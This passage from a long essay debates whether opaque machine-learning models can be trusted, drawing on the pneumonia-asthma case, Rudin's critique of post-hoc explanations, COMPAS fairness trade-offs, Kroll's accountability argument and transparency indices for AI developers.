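A model can lose much of its value in a new place even if nothing about the disease has changed. Suppose a model detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are sick, it flags 450 sick people and 50 healthy ones, so nine alarms in ten are right. In a screening programme where 10 of 1,000 people are sick, it flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so 11 alarms in 12 are false, even though the model is still right about 90% of people.

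Anyone who knows the new rate of disease can predict this problem without looking inside the model. A change in what the inputs mean is harder to predict. Aspirin's effect depends on human physiology, which stays much the same from year to year. A diagnostic model may also depend on how a hospital words its records or which scanner it owns, and the hospital can change those quickly. Someone who knows what the model relies on may be able to foresee the errors such a change would cause, but otherwise the hospital can find them only after they occur.

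Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the company now called FICO, made Lipton's point about changing conditions in another reply to Breiman's essay. The company monitored its models, rebuilt some of the main ones every 18 to 24 months, and deliberately limited the influence of any single input in case that input's meaning shifted. Hoadley once had a rarer kind of evidence, test samples taken one, two and three years after the original, and one large scorecard beat a smaller one on all of them. That is much better support for relying on a model than a single test set from the year the company built it.

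Breiman accepted the point and replied that the remedy was to collect data in the new conditions and rebuild the model. This works when outcomes are known quickly. The simplified example in Hoadley's reply predicts whether a cardholder will fall seriously behind on payments in the next six months, so the lender soon learns whether the prediction was right. But Undark also describes a model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years. If a change in equipment made those predictions inaccurate, the full outcomes that would reveal the problem might not be known for five years.

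The essay's test makes sense if new cases will resemble the test cases. Kass (2021), looking back on the essay in *The Two Cultures*, considers that assumption reasonable in many business and technological settings but very strange in most of science, where researchers trust a result because it holds up in different laboratories, with different equipment and even in different species. Rodu and Baiocchi (2023), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, call judging a model by its results alone "outcome reasoning". It usually takes the form of a contest in which everyone predicts the same test data and the best score wins. They find that such a contest gives no foundation for using the winner in the real world, although they identify a class of problems for which judging by results can be enough.

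### Whether human experts meet the standard

Another defence of opaque models is that the people they would replace cannot fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, replying to a House of Lords committee. The committee had said in 2018 that no AI system should be able to affect a person's life substantially unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. A human loan officer, for example, may be swayed within seconds by an applicant's clothes and then sincerely give some other reason for refusing. Nobody requires neuroscientists to trace the process in the officer's brain, and they could not do so.

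People explain their actions by citing what they believe and want. For example, Mary stayed home on Saturday because she had spent too much that week and is saving for a house. A full account of her neurons would not help anyone who wanted to know why she stayed in. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation for automated decisions, but think it should entitle people to this kind of reason, not to a description of a network's internals. They argue that demanding more of machines is a double standard that could keep better systems out of the fields that need them most.

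Some evidence suggests that people do apply a double standard. In three experiments by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers' explanation, as reported by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, is that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

But a double standard can be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that humans are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous, because human minds are broadly alike and people have had a long time to learn how they go wrong. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. A biased loan officer will probably be biased in familiar ways, whereas a model might discriminate in a new way that nobody thinks to look for. Hill's more extreme example is an AI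 that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do.

Hill does not document a case of such novel discrimination, and the difference is one of degree. London points out that people can measure and improve a model's reliability far more easily than a clinician's. An auditor can run 10,000 loan applications through a fixed model, then change only the applicant's sex and run them again, which would be impractical with a loan officer. The comparison with humans therefore defeats the claim that opacity alone should rule a model out, but the model's owner still has a good deal of testing to do, because less is known about how the model fails than about how people fail.

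### Krishnan on the word "interpretability"

The philosopher Maya Krishnan rejects both sides' framing of the dispute. She argues that nobody has defined "interpretability" precisely for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a particular technical property provides it. In her view, people who ask for it usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that a model does not discriminate. Interpretability is one possible way to get those things, and critics who treat its absence as the problem overlook the other ways.

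The argument that a model can be judged by its outputs is persuasive for some goals. A bank that wants to know whether its model wrongly rejects women more often than men can compare the error rates, if it has recorded applicants' sex and can find out which rejected applicants would have repaid. Reading the model's weights might not help, since an input such as occupation can stand in for sex even if no one intended it.

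The first half of the argument goes too far. Lipton's strictest test is precise enough to apply, since it clearly separates the loan model from Kimi K3. The word has several meanings, so people who use it should specify which one they mean. The substitutes are also poor for at least one goal. The 1990s pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had been giving them intensive care, and its test score did not reveal this problem.

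## The case for models that people can follow

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk came from a University of Pittsburgh project in the mid-1990s. Hospital care for pneumonia cost about 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, and the researchers wanted a model that could identify the patients who would be safe at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that uses only a few findings about the patient and is simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper.

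### A rule about asthma

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the larger of two sets of patient records and found little difference in accuracy. This set covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Among the roughly 30% of patients whom each model rated least likely to die, fewer than 1.5% died.

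A neural network did much better than logistic regression on the smaller set, which covered 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports an AUC of 0.863 for the network and 0.774 for the regression. These models predicted any "dire outcome", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, and more than half of those 79 survived.

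The gap exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The regression scored 0.829 when the researchers trained it on 800 patients instead of 1,601, and they suggested that its way of selecting inputs might have made it worse. A set of if-then rules scored 0.851, and simple Bayes, which treats each finding as a separate piece of evidence, scored 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the network.

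The network was still a strong candidate for a clinical trial until one of the rules made the researchers reconsider. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program trained on one of the two sets produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to hospital sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

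Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of all patients. If all the asthmatic patients went to intensive care, the records show only the 5% rate, and a model trained on them rates asthma as low risk. If doctors followed that rating and sent 100 such patients home, 20 would die instead of 5. The test data cannot reveal the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in the test set also went to intensive care, and 5% of them died, as the model predicted.

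Ambrosino and colleagues had warned of the general problem in 1995. The larger set covered only hospital patients, so any model trained on it relied on the assumption that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well at home. Adding patients treated at home did not fully solve the problem. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues calculated that following the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and 5 of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. But at least 114 of the 394 had received hospital care, and nobody knows how they would have done without it.

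### Why fixing asthma was not enough

The researchers inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern, since a less accurate method had found it. They had several ways to repair that one fault. They could have retrained the network without asthmatic patients, removed asthma from its inputs, or relabelled every asthmatic patient as a death. (Caruana said in 2017 that removing such inputs does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that other inputs, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information.)

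The researchers were more worried about faults they had not found. The network was more accurate than the rules, so it might have learned patterns that the rules missed, and some of those could be just as dangerous. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers had no list of what the network had learned to review with a doctor.

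They chose logistic regression instead. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

The episode shows a problem with London's proposal to judge medical models by clinical trials. A trial of the network might well have revealed the asthma problem, but it would have done so by sending asthmatic patients home unless their doctors overruled the model. Reading the regression's weights revealed the problem without putting anyone at risk.

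### Adding up graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of the 14,199 hospital patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. The weights in a plain logistic regression are fixed, so ten more years of age add as much to the score at 30 as at 80. A generalized additive model, which statisticians invented in the 1980s, replaces each weight with a curve:

risk score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

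Here β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone. If x₁ is age, f₁ is a curve that gives the number of points for each age. The model only adds the curves together, so a person can plot each one and read it separately. But a sum of separate curves cannot represent two inputs that matter in combination, as high debt and a missed payment did in the loan model. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of inputs:

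risk score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A pairwise term can be plotted as a heat map, a coloured grid with one input along each side. The training program fits the single curves first, then ranks every possible pair by how much it helps explain the remaining errors. The 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs, of which the final model used 10, so it consists of 56 graphs.

To turn the total score into a probability of death, the model uses the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to about 10%, close to the death rate in the records. Being 86 adds about 0.35, which brings the score to −1.85 and the probability to 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another point, for a score of −0.85 and a probability of 30%. (This assumes that the patient's other terms are all zero.)

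Experts can also edit the model one graph at a time. Because the training program shifts each graph so that its average over the training patients is zero, deleting one does not bias the predictions up or down overall. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and a doctor could delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. The size of that increase has to come from medical judgement or other data, because the records do not show what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care.

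The additive model reached an AUC of 0.8576 on the test patients, compared with 0.8432 for logistic regression, 0.8460 for a random forest and 0.8493 for boosted trees, another method that combines many trees. Most of its small lead over logistic regression probably came from its curves. The regression used ranges that doctors had drawn up, such as ages 40 to 54, and when the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Caruana later described the additive model as equal to the best neural networks of the 1990s.

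### Other misleading patterns

The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was the cause, as with asthma. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. The researchers on the original project had missed these patterns even though they had readable models because, Caruana explains, the rule-learning program never produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. The network had probably learned these patterns, so the researchers' fear of undiscovered faults was reasonable.

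The way the database stored measurements caused another problem. It recorded a heart rate as 0 if the rate was normal or if nobody had measured it, which was the case for 91% of patients. It contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, so the model's curve across that range isn't based on data from any patients. A hospital that entered a healthy rate of 80 would get a score from that part of the curve. Tests on patients from the same database could not reveal this fault either.

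Whether a pattern is a mistake can depend on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many customers will die should keep the asthma pattern, because asthmatic patients do die less often under the care they now receive. But a hospital deciding which patients to send home has to remove the pattern.

Readable graphs can still mislead people who assume they show causes. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed patients' activity or health insurance, but they could not rule out chance or another variable. Retraining the model with different inputs could also change the curves for the inputs that remained.

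A large additive model is also hard to review. The researchers built another one, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They sorted the terms by how much each contributed to an individual patient's prediction, rather than trying to present the whole model. For one patient, the largest contributions came from the number of previous hospital stays. A list like this shows what actually produced one prediction, but a doctor who reads only such lists could easily miss an error like the asthma one among the other terms.

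### Rudin's dilemma

A developer can keep a black box and train a simpler model to imitate it, then offer the simpler model as an explanation. Rudin objects that if the explanation matched the black box completely, people could use the explanation instead of the black box, and if it does not match completely, it is sometimes wrong. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one decision in ten, and a person looking at a single decision cannot tell whether it is one of those. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box, and that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow directly.

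An imitation that matches a black box's outputs can still explain them wrongly, because it may calculate them differently. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, but not race. Since race is correlated with both, an imitation could use race to make nearly the same predictions. A black defendant would then be told, falsely, that the model predicted their arrest because of their race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of error with COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a formula that included race to the tool's scores, then accused the tool of depending on race.

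*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) explains why the argument is limited to high-stakes decisions. Machine learning developed mainly for tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a few mistakes do little harm, but even one mistake may be unacceptable in a high-stakes decision.

Rudin also describes practical problems with COMPAS that an explanation would not fix. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must weigh it themselves, and some may not know this. It also requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, since 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73. With a three-input model, about 3% of forms would contain an error.

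As an alternative, Rudin presents a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS chose the list by minimising this quantity:

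share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least λ. If λ is 0.01, that means a reduction of at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida records in under a minute.

Rules like these do not suit photographs, because a single pixel means little. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. Such a network might compare a bird's head with the head of a known sparrow. A person can see which comparisons led to the answer, although the similarities still come from the layers of an ordinary network.

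### When an imperfect explanation is useful

An explanation can be incomplete without being false, but the first half of Rudin's dilemma assumes that it has to stand in for the whole model. For the loan applicant who scored 1.0, the statement "without the high debt, your score would have been 0.4" is exactly true, and the bank can check it by submitting the altered application, even if nobody there can read the formula. Such statements, called counterfactual explanations, can be right every time, but they don't replace the model, because the bank needs it to produce them.

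Rudin doubts that counterfactual explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from one person to another, and knowing it does not help a judge weigh facts that the model leaves out. These are good reasons to want more than a counterfactual, but they do not show that counterfactuals are unreliable.

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help people who are looking for faults, so the second half of the dilemma, that nobody can rely on such an explanation, is too strict for them. The pneumonia rules were not built to imitate the network, yet they led the researchers to a dangerous pattern that it had probably learned. Researchers can check each suspicion separately, so they lose only time on a false one. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, a talk against using such models in critical settings, Caruana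 proposed training readable models to imitate a network to find out what it had learned.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" in some images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin also concedes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this.

The dilemma has more force when a hospital wants to show that a model is safe. The pneumonia rules exposed the asthma pattern but not the ones for chest pain and heart disease, so a hospital that relied on them to clear the network would have missed those. It also has force when a court owes a defendant the reason for a decision. If one explanation in ten is wrong, some defendants will spend their time contesting a reason that had nothing to do with their score. (The figure of one in ten is Rudin's illustration, not a measured error rate.)

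However, distrust of the black box does not follow from distrust of the explanation, as Rudin claims it does. If a model had improved patients' health in a randomised trial, a poor explanation of it would not invalidate that result.

### Who profits, and a proposed law

Rudin argues that institutions pay for black boxes, even where simple models would work as well, because sellers profit from opacity. A company can sell licences for COMPAS but would struggle to sell three rules that a court clerk could memorise. The company also doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes, since a typing error in a risk score could keep someone in prison for years while the seller loses nothing.

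Rudin's other example is BreezoMeter, a company whose secret air-quality model Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin suggests the company might never have developed the model if transparency had been required.

These examples show that opacity can be profitable, but not that sellers make models complicated to hide them. Rudin herself says COMPAS is probably simple, so its owner profits from secrecy alone. She also says black boxes are popular because interpretable models take more effort to build and many organisations have no analysts trained to build them.

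The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who led investigations at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch until 2026, restated Rudin's case in his newsletter, Gargant'IA, on 25 November 2026. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, quotes him as arguing that explaining a black box is impossible by definition. He reasons that if the explanations are always right, the system is no longer a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them. The argument doesn't support so strong a claim, because a bank could give every applicant a true counterfactual without knowing how its model works. Kayser-Bril also criticises researchers who have turned from explaining black boxes to studying users' psychology in order to redesign the systems to inspire trust.

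He suggests that the law could require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin had suggested a similar rule for certain high-stakes decisions, and a weaker one that would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. Rudin also suggested paying developers a lump sum to replace the lost licence fees, and releasing their models to the public.

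In the pneumonia study, the effect of such a law would have depended on which interpretable model was compared with the network. The network scored 0.863, clearly better than the regression's 0.774, so a seller who had tried only the regression could have kept the network. But the if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's score, so a regulator who had tried them might have banned the network. The law would therefore have to specify who builds the interpretable model and how hard they must try. It would also have to define equal performance, because a test on 686 patients can miss a real difference. Cooper and colleagues argued that even small gains in accuracy matter for a disease as common and costly as pneumonia.

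A law based on test scores would also have the weakness that the asthma case exposed. If the network had beaten every interpretable model by a clear margin, the proposed rule would have allowed a hospital to use it, and the hospital could not have learned of the problem with asthma patients from the network's score.

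## The case that opacity is a choice made by institutions

Rudin blames sellers for profiting from black boxes. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, goes further and denies that any computer system has to be a black box. On this view, people who call a system inscrutable are looking at its inner workings, when the decisions that matter are made by the people who choose and deploy it. Those people can explain what they decided and why, and any failure to do so is their fault, not the technology's.

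### What a bank could still answer

Suppose the bank with the seven-weight loan formula replaces it with a network that nobody can follow. Someone at the bank still judged the network fit for scoring applicants and had reasons for thinking so. Kroll's argument starts from that judgement and works through what lies behind it. The bank had a purpose, turned it into requirements, gathered data, tested the result and (if it was competent) kept records along the way. An examiner can ask about each of these:

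| What the examiner looks at | What the examiner asks |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the score for, and who decided that a model should produce it? |
| Specification | What must the model always or never do? Which alternatives did the bank reject, and why? |
| Data | Whose loans are in the records, and who is missing? |
| Tests | How often is the model wrong, and about whom? What result would have stopped the launch? |
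| Records | What did the model receive and return in each case, and can the bank reproduce it? |

The examiner can review the whole table without doing any calculations with the model's weights. One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns from borrowers' clothes. Well-dressed people may repay more often because they tend to earn more, but the clothes do not make them creditworthy, and an applicant who knew about the model could borrow a suit to look like a better risk. A reviewer who finds clothing among the inputs can reject the model immediately.

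Kroll considers publishing the program's code neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system, since code does not show who set the requirements or what else they considered. In Kroll's view, a bank that ran a learning program over its records without asking what the result should measure has committed malpractice, and should not be able to excuse itself by calling the result mysterious.

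Kroll also rejects complexity as an excuse, because aircraft systems are complicated too and their makers still give strong guarantees of safety. But aircraft systems are easier to check than learned models. Engineers can start from a requirement, for example that a pilot's control always moves the matching surface on the plane, and design and check the parts to meet it. Training produces a network's weights without specifying parts like these, and Kroll concedes that methods for testing a learned model from the inside were far from settled.

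The pneumonia project gives some idea of how much one can learn from these questions. Ambrosino and colleagues' warning about hospital records answers the table's question about data, but it did not identify asthma as the problem, which the researchers discovered by reading a rule.

### Measuring COMPAS from outside

Institutions do not always let examiners see their documents, so Kroll also wants people to measure what a system does. ProPublica did this with COMPAS. Besides making the claim about race that Rudin disputes, it found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

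The cause need not lie in any weight. Suppose that 60% of the people a tool rates as high risk are later arrested, and 20% of those it rates as low risk, whatever their race. Now take two groups of 1,000 people with different arrest rates:

| | Group with 500 later arrests | Group with 400 later arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 750 | 500 |
| Rated high risk but not arrested | 300 | 200 |
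| Everyone not arrested | 500 | 600 |
| Share of those not arrested whom the tool rated high risk | 60% | 33% |

A given rating corresponds to the same chance of arrest in both groups, which makes their false alarm rates unequal. As long as the groups' arrest rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, the designers can equalise either the meaning of the ratings or the false alarm rates, but not both, so somebody has to choose. This is Kroll's strongest example because that disputed choice belongs in the specification, and a judge could read the entire formula without finding it.

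It also shows why Kroll doubts that a right to individual explanations would end opacity. A defendant given a perfect explanation of their own score would learn nothing about the false alarms, which can be seen only when someone compares thousands of scores.

### From "nobody can follow it" to "nobody is to blame"

Longo and Kudina note that the legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularised the idea of the black box in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about secrecy in finance and internet search. Pasquale describes several ways a company can keep outsiders from learning how its systems work. It can lock its information away, use the law to bind insiders to silence, or answer an investigator with millions of pages of documents. Only the last method produces what looks like complexity, and the company does so on purpose.

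Institutions can also use a system's real complexity to avoid answering for its results. *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) discusses the scholar Dan McQuillan's warning about police work in Chicago. An algorithm there used risk factors such as earlier arrests and known associates to produce a "heat list" of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a police commander visited the people on it to warn them. McQuillan observes that police will sometimes act on an algorithm while saying they do not understand its reasoning. If such a list is biased, the people on it have no stated rule to challenge, and the police can present the bias as the computer's finding.

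*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) describes a way of talking that makes it easier for institutions to choose opacity. People present deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) both as magic that science cannot yet explain and as a reliable detector of who people really are. The paper is mainly about models that succeed, at least by their designers' measure.

Campolo and Crawford's main example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, whose model distinguished gay from heterosexual men in photographs 81% of the time and gay from heterosexual women 71% of the time. Human judges scored 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford point out that the photographs came from a dating website, that workers hired online had removed every face that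 was not white, and that the study recognised only two genders and two orientations. These choices limit what the 81% figure means, and people can see this without understanding the network.

Campolo and Crawford argue that talking about AI as magic puts a system's makers beyond liability, because they can always ask "how could we have known?" *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) likewise treats appeals to magic as a strategy for avoiding responsibility. Campolo and Crawford's evidence is only about how people talk, and they do not describe a case in which a system's makers escaped paying damages this way.

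"Nobody can follow how the model reached this output" is a bad excuse for saying that nobody can answer for it. The excuse works only if answering for something requires following how it happened, and people do not normally accept that. The owner of a dog that bites a child cannot explain what went on in the dog's brain, but can explain why it was off the lead. Likewise, a bank may not know why its network refused a particular applicant, but it does know who approved the network, which groups they tested it on, and whether staff could overrule it.

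Kroll makes a similar point about medicine, where doctors often cannot foresee how a treatment will turn out but are still responsible for meeting a standard of care. He argues that treating a model's effects as unforeseeable, like the weather, "pre-apologizes" for its failures.

Opacity can still reduce the blame for a particular error. Kroll counts harm as malpractice only if more responsible conduct could have avoided it. If the bank tested its network thoroughly and an unforeseen combination of inputs produced a wrong refusal, it is hard to blame the bank for failing to predict it. But the bank can still correct the refusal. *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (2021) proposes contestability for such cases, which means giving people a way to challenge an output even if nobody can explain it.

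It is hard to say how much testing is enough. Kroll admitted in 2018 that almost nobody had explored what counts as sufficiently responsible conduct. Without a standard, even if an institution answers every question in the table, nobody can say whether its answers are good enough.

### Objections to the metaphor

Some critics would drop the phrase "black box" altogether. Longo and Kudina compare people who look for an algorithm's politics in its code to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who tours the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as if it were one more building. They think the black box metaphor encourages the same kind of mistake by suggesting that whatever is politically important is hidden inside the machine, and that the machine acts on its users from outside, when users in fact interpret, dispute and adapt to what it produces.

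Kroll also argues that the phrase involves a category error, but a different one, in which critics attribute to a machine the values of the people who designed and used it.

Examining a model can sometimes answer a political question, although Longo and Kudina are right that a company could publish its code and leave the public no better able to judge it. The owner of COMPAS, for example, could settle whether it uses race by publishing the formula. The asthma error, which would also have mattered to patients, was visible as a single negative weight.

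Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, examines what a person who asks for an explanation is missing. French schoolteachers put the title's question to struggling pupils, who often cannot answer because they would have to understand part of the lesson to know which part they had missed. People who ask about an algorithm may be in the same position. Demichelis separates three things they could lack. The article's example of an image model that confused snowy landscapes with wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, helps illustrate them.

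- They may not know which parts of the picture influenced the answer. An explanation that highlights the snow would tell them.
- They may not know how the system calculates. A full printout of the arithmetic would show them, although they might not comprehend it.
- They may want the rule by which the model applies the word "wolf". Demichelis thinks no one can supply this, for machines or for people.

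The argument for the last of these comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn words from examples of their use, not from rules. Any rule for using "wolf" would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. Demichelis concludes that neural networks cannot be completely explained, and that people can hope only for partial interpretations.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because a park ranger who learns that the model relies on snow knows not to use it in summer and doesn't need a complete theory of the word "wolf". Demichelis would not object to that, and warns that theoretical talk about the limits of interpretation can conceal "bad faith, laziness, or even complicity".

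A rejected loan applicant may not know who can reverse the decision. Demichelis quotes the philosopher Fabio Paglieri's suggestion that people should also ask who gains from a system. A user who wants to know why a website keeps recommending certain posts may learn more from its advertising business than from the weights of its recommendation model.

### What outsiders can see of the leading models

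OpenAI's staff can examine the weights and activations of the model behind ChatGPT, look through its training data and train altered copies to see what changes. Everyone else can type a question, read the answer, and read whatever OpenAI publishes.

Lo thinks people exaggerate one part of this advantage. The engineers who train a large model understand its weights no better than outsiders would. Their real advantage is knowing how they collected the data, which model they chose and how they set it up, all of which an auditor could check. The training code is fairly short, because it mostly calls standard software libraries, and developers usually run it separately from the finished product. Lo therefore proposes compulsory outside audits of the training process, modelled on financial audits.

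This undermines the idea that complexity justifies concealment, but the two sides are not as equal as Lo suggests. Someone who can experiment on a model's weights can learn things that prompting alone would never reveal. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, and described technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors work inside a model without leaking it. Anyone with enough hardware can already work inside Kimi K3, but doing so with the model behind ChatGPT requires OpenAI's permission.

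Lo also expected companies to have trouble claiming trade secrecy, because so little of what makes a model distinctive is in its code. Companies have instead claimed secrecy for their training data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of this data under 12 headings, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* reports that many companies regard the choice and cleaning of data as their "secret recipe". Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) reports that xAI appealed after losing its first attempt.

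Researchers have tried to measure how much developers reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100, and its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects harder marking. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Meta, which had been in the index before, dropped from 60 to 31.

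*Silent Updates* (2026) scores what providers disclose about their models after release. These disclosures matter because an audit of one version may not describe the version people are using a month later. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, checks models against documentation criteria from the European Union's AI Act.

| Measurement | What it covers | Average | Lowest | Highest |
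|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 companies, 100 indicators | 40% | xAI and Midjourney, 14% | IBM, 95% |
| *Silent Updates* | 9 providers, disclosure after release | 44% | Meta, 22% | OpenAI, 62% |
| *MÖVE* | 39 models, 21 questions | 64% | Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, 43% | Apertus 70B, 90% |

The averages are not comparable, since each project asked different questions about a different set of companies or models. (The top ten models in *MÖVE* all have published weights.) The range within the first row is more informative. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports scores of 95 for IBM and 14 for xAI. Both companies train networks far too large to follow by hand, so complexity cannot explain the 81-point gap. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes such differences mainly to how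 much each company chooses to prioritize transparency.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. They reviewed five published summaries, mostly by open-source developers, and four passed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model designed to comply with the Act, got top marks throughout. If a small team can write such a summary, a large company can too, though it may have more to lose from lawsuits over what the summary reveals.

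*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about monitoring a model through its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first standard release document from any developer to state how much this monitoring helps. The audit relied on the companies' published documents and research. The paper recommends that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat it with deeper access.

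### Disclosure without understanding

Publishing more about a model does not necessarily make it easier to follow, and Kimi K3 is an example. Releasing a model's weights also does not reveal the decisions that Kroll wants to examine. Exame notes that DeepSeek and Meta, which have both released model weights, score low on the transparency index.

Lists of training data have a similar limitation. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that laws requiring them do not reveal the practices, standards and rationales that shaped the system. In a summary of its data, for example, a developer may state that it removed offensive text without saying what counted as offensive or who decided. Still, data can be worth seeing even if nobody understands the model trained on it. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that outside researchers were able to find child sexual abuse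 material in a widely used set of training images only because they had access to the images.

Companies also have respectable reasons for secrecy. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) lists safety, security and privacy among the grounds that developers give. Someone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and training data may contain personal records. A bank that published its loan formula would help dishonest applicants game it. These are reasons not to publish, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse a confidential inspection, which companies already allow when auditors examine their accounts.

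A harder problem for Kroll is that the argument suits the bank's network better than it suits a chatbot. A loan model has one purpose, and the bank can write down in advance what would count as failure. OpenAI cannot list everything people will use ChatGPT for, so no specification or set of tests can cover every use. Even if the company's documents were complete and honest, an auditor who read them all might not know whether the model contains a harmful behaviour that no test has triggered. Releasing a model in that state is a decision, and the public can ask the company to defend it. But openness alone cannot remove the uncertainty, because the company's own engineers do not know the answer either.

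## The case that a network's workings can be discovered

OpenAI's engineers may not know everything their model could do, but they are in a much better position than Ashby's observer, who had only a sealed box. They can record every weight and activation, change any of them, and run the same input again to see the effect. Neuroscientists can do very little of this with a living brain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability conclude that a network is opaque because nobody has yet worked out how to read it, and that research can make it less so.

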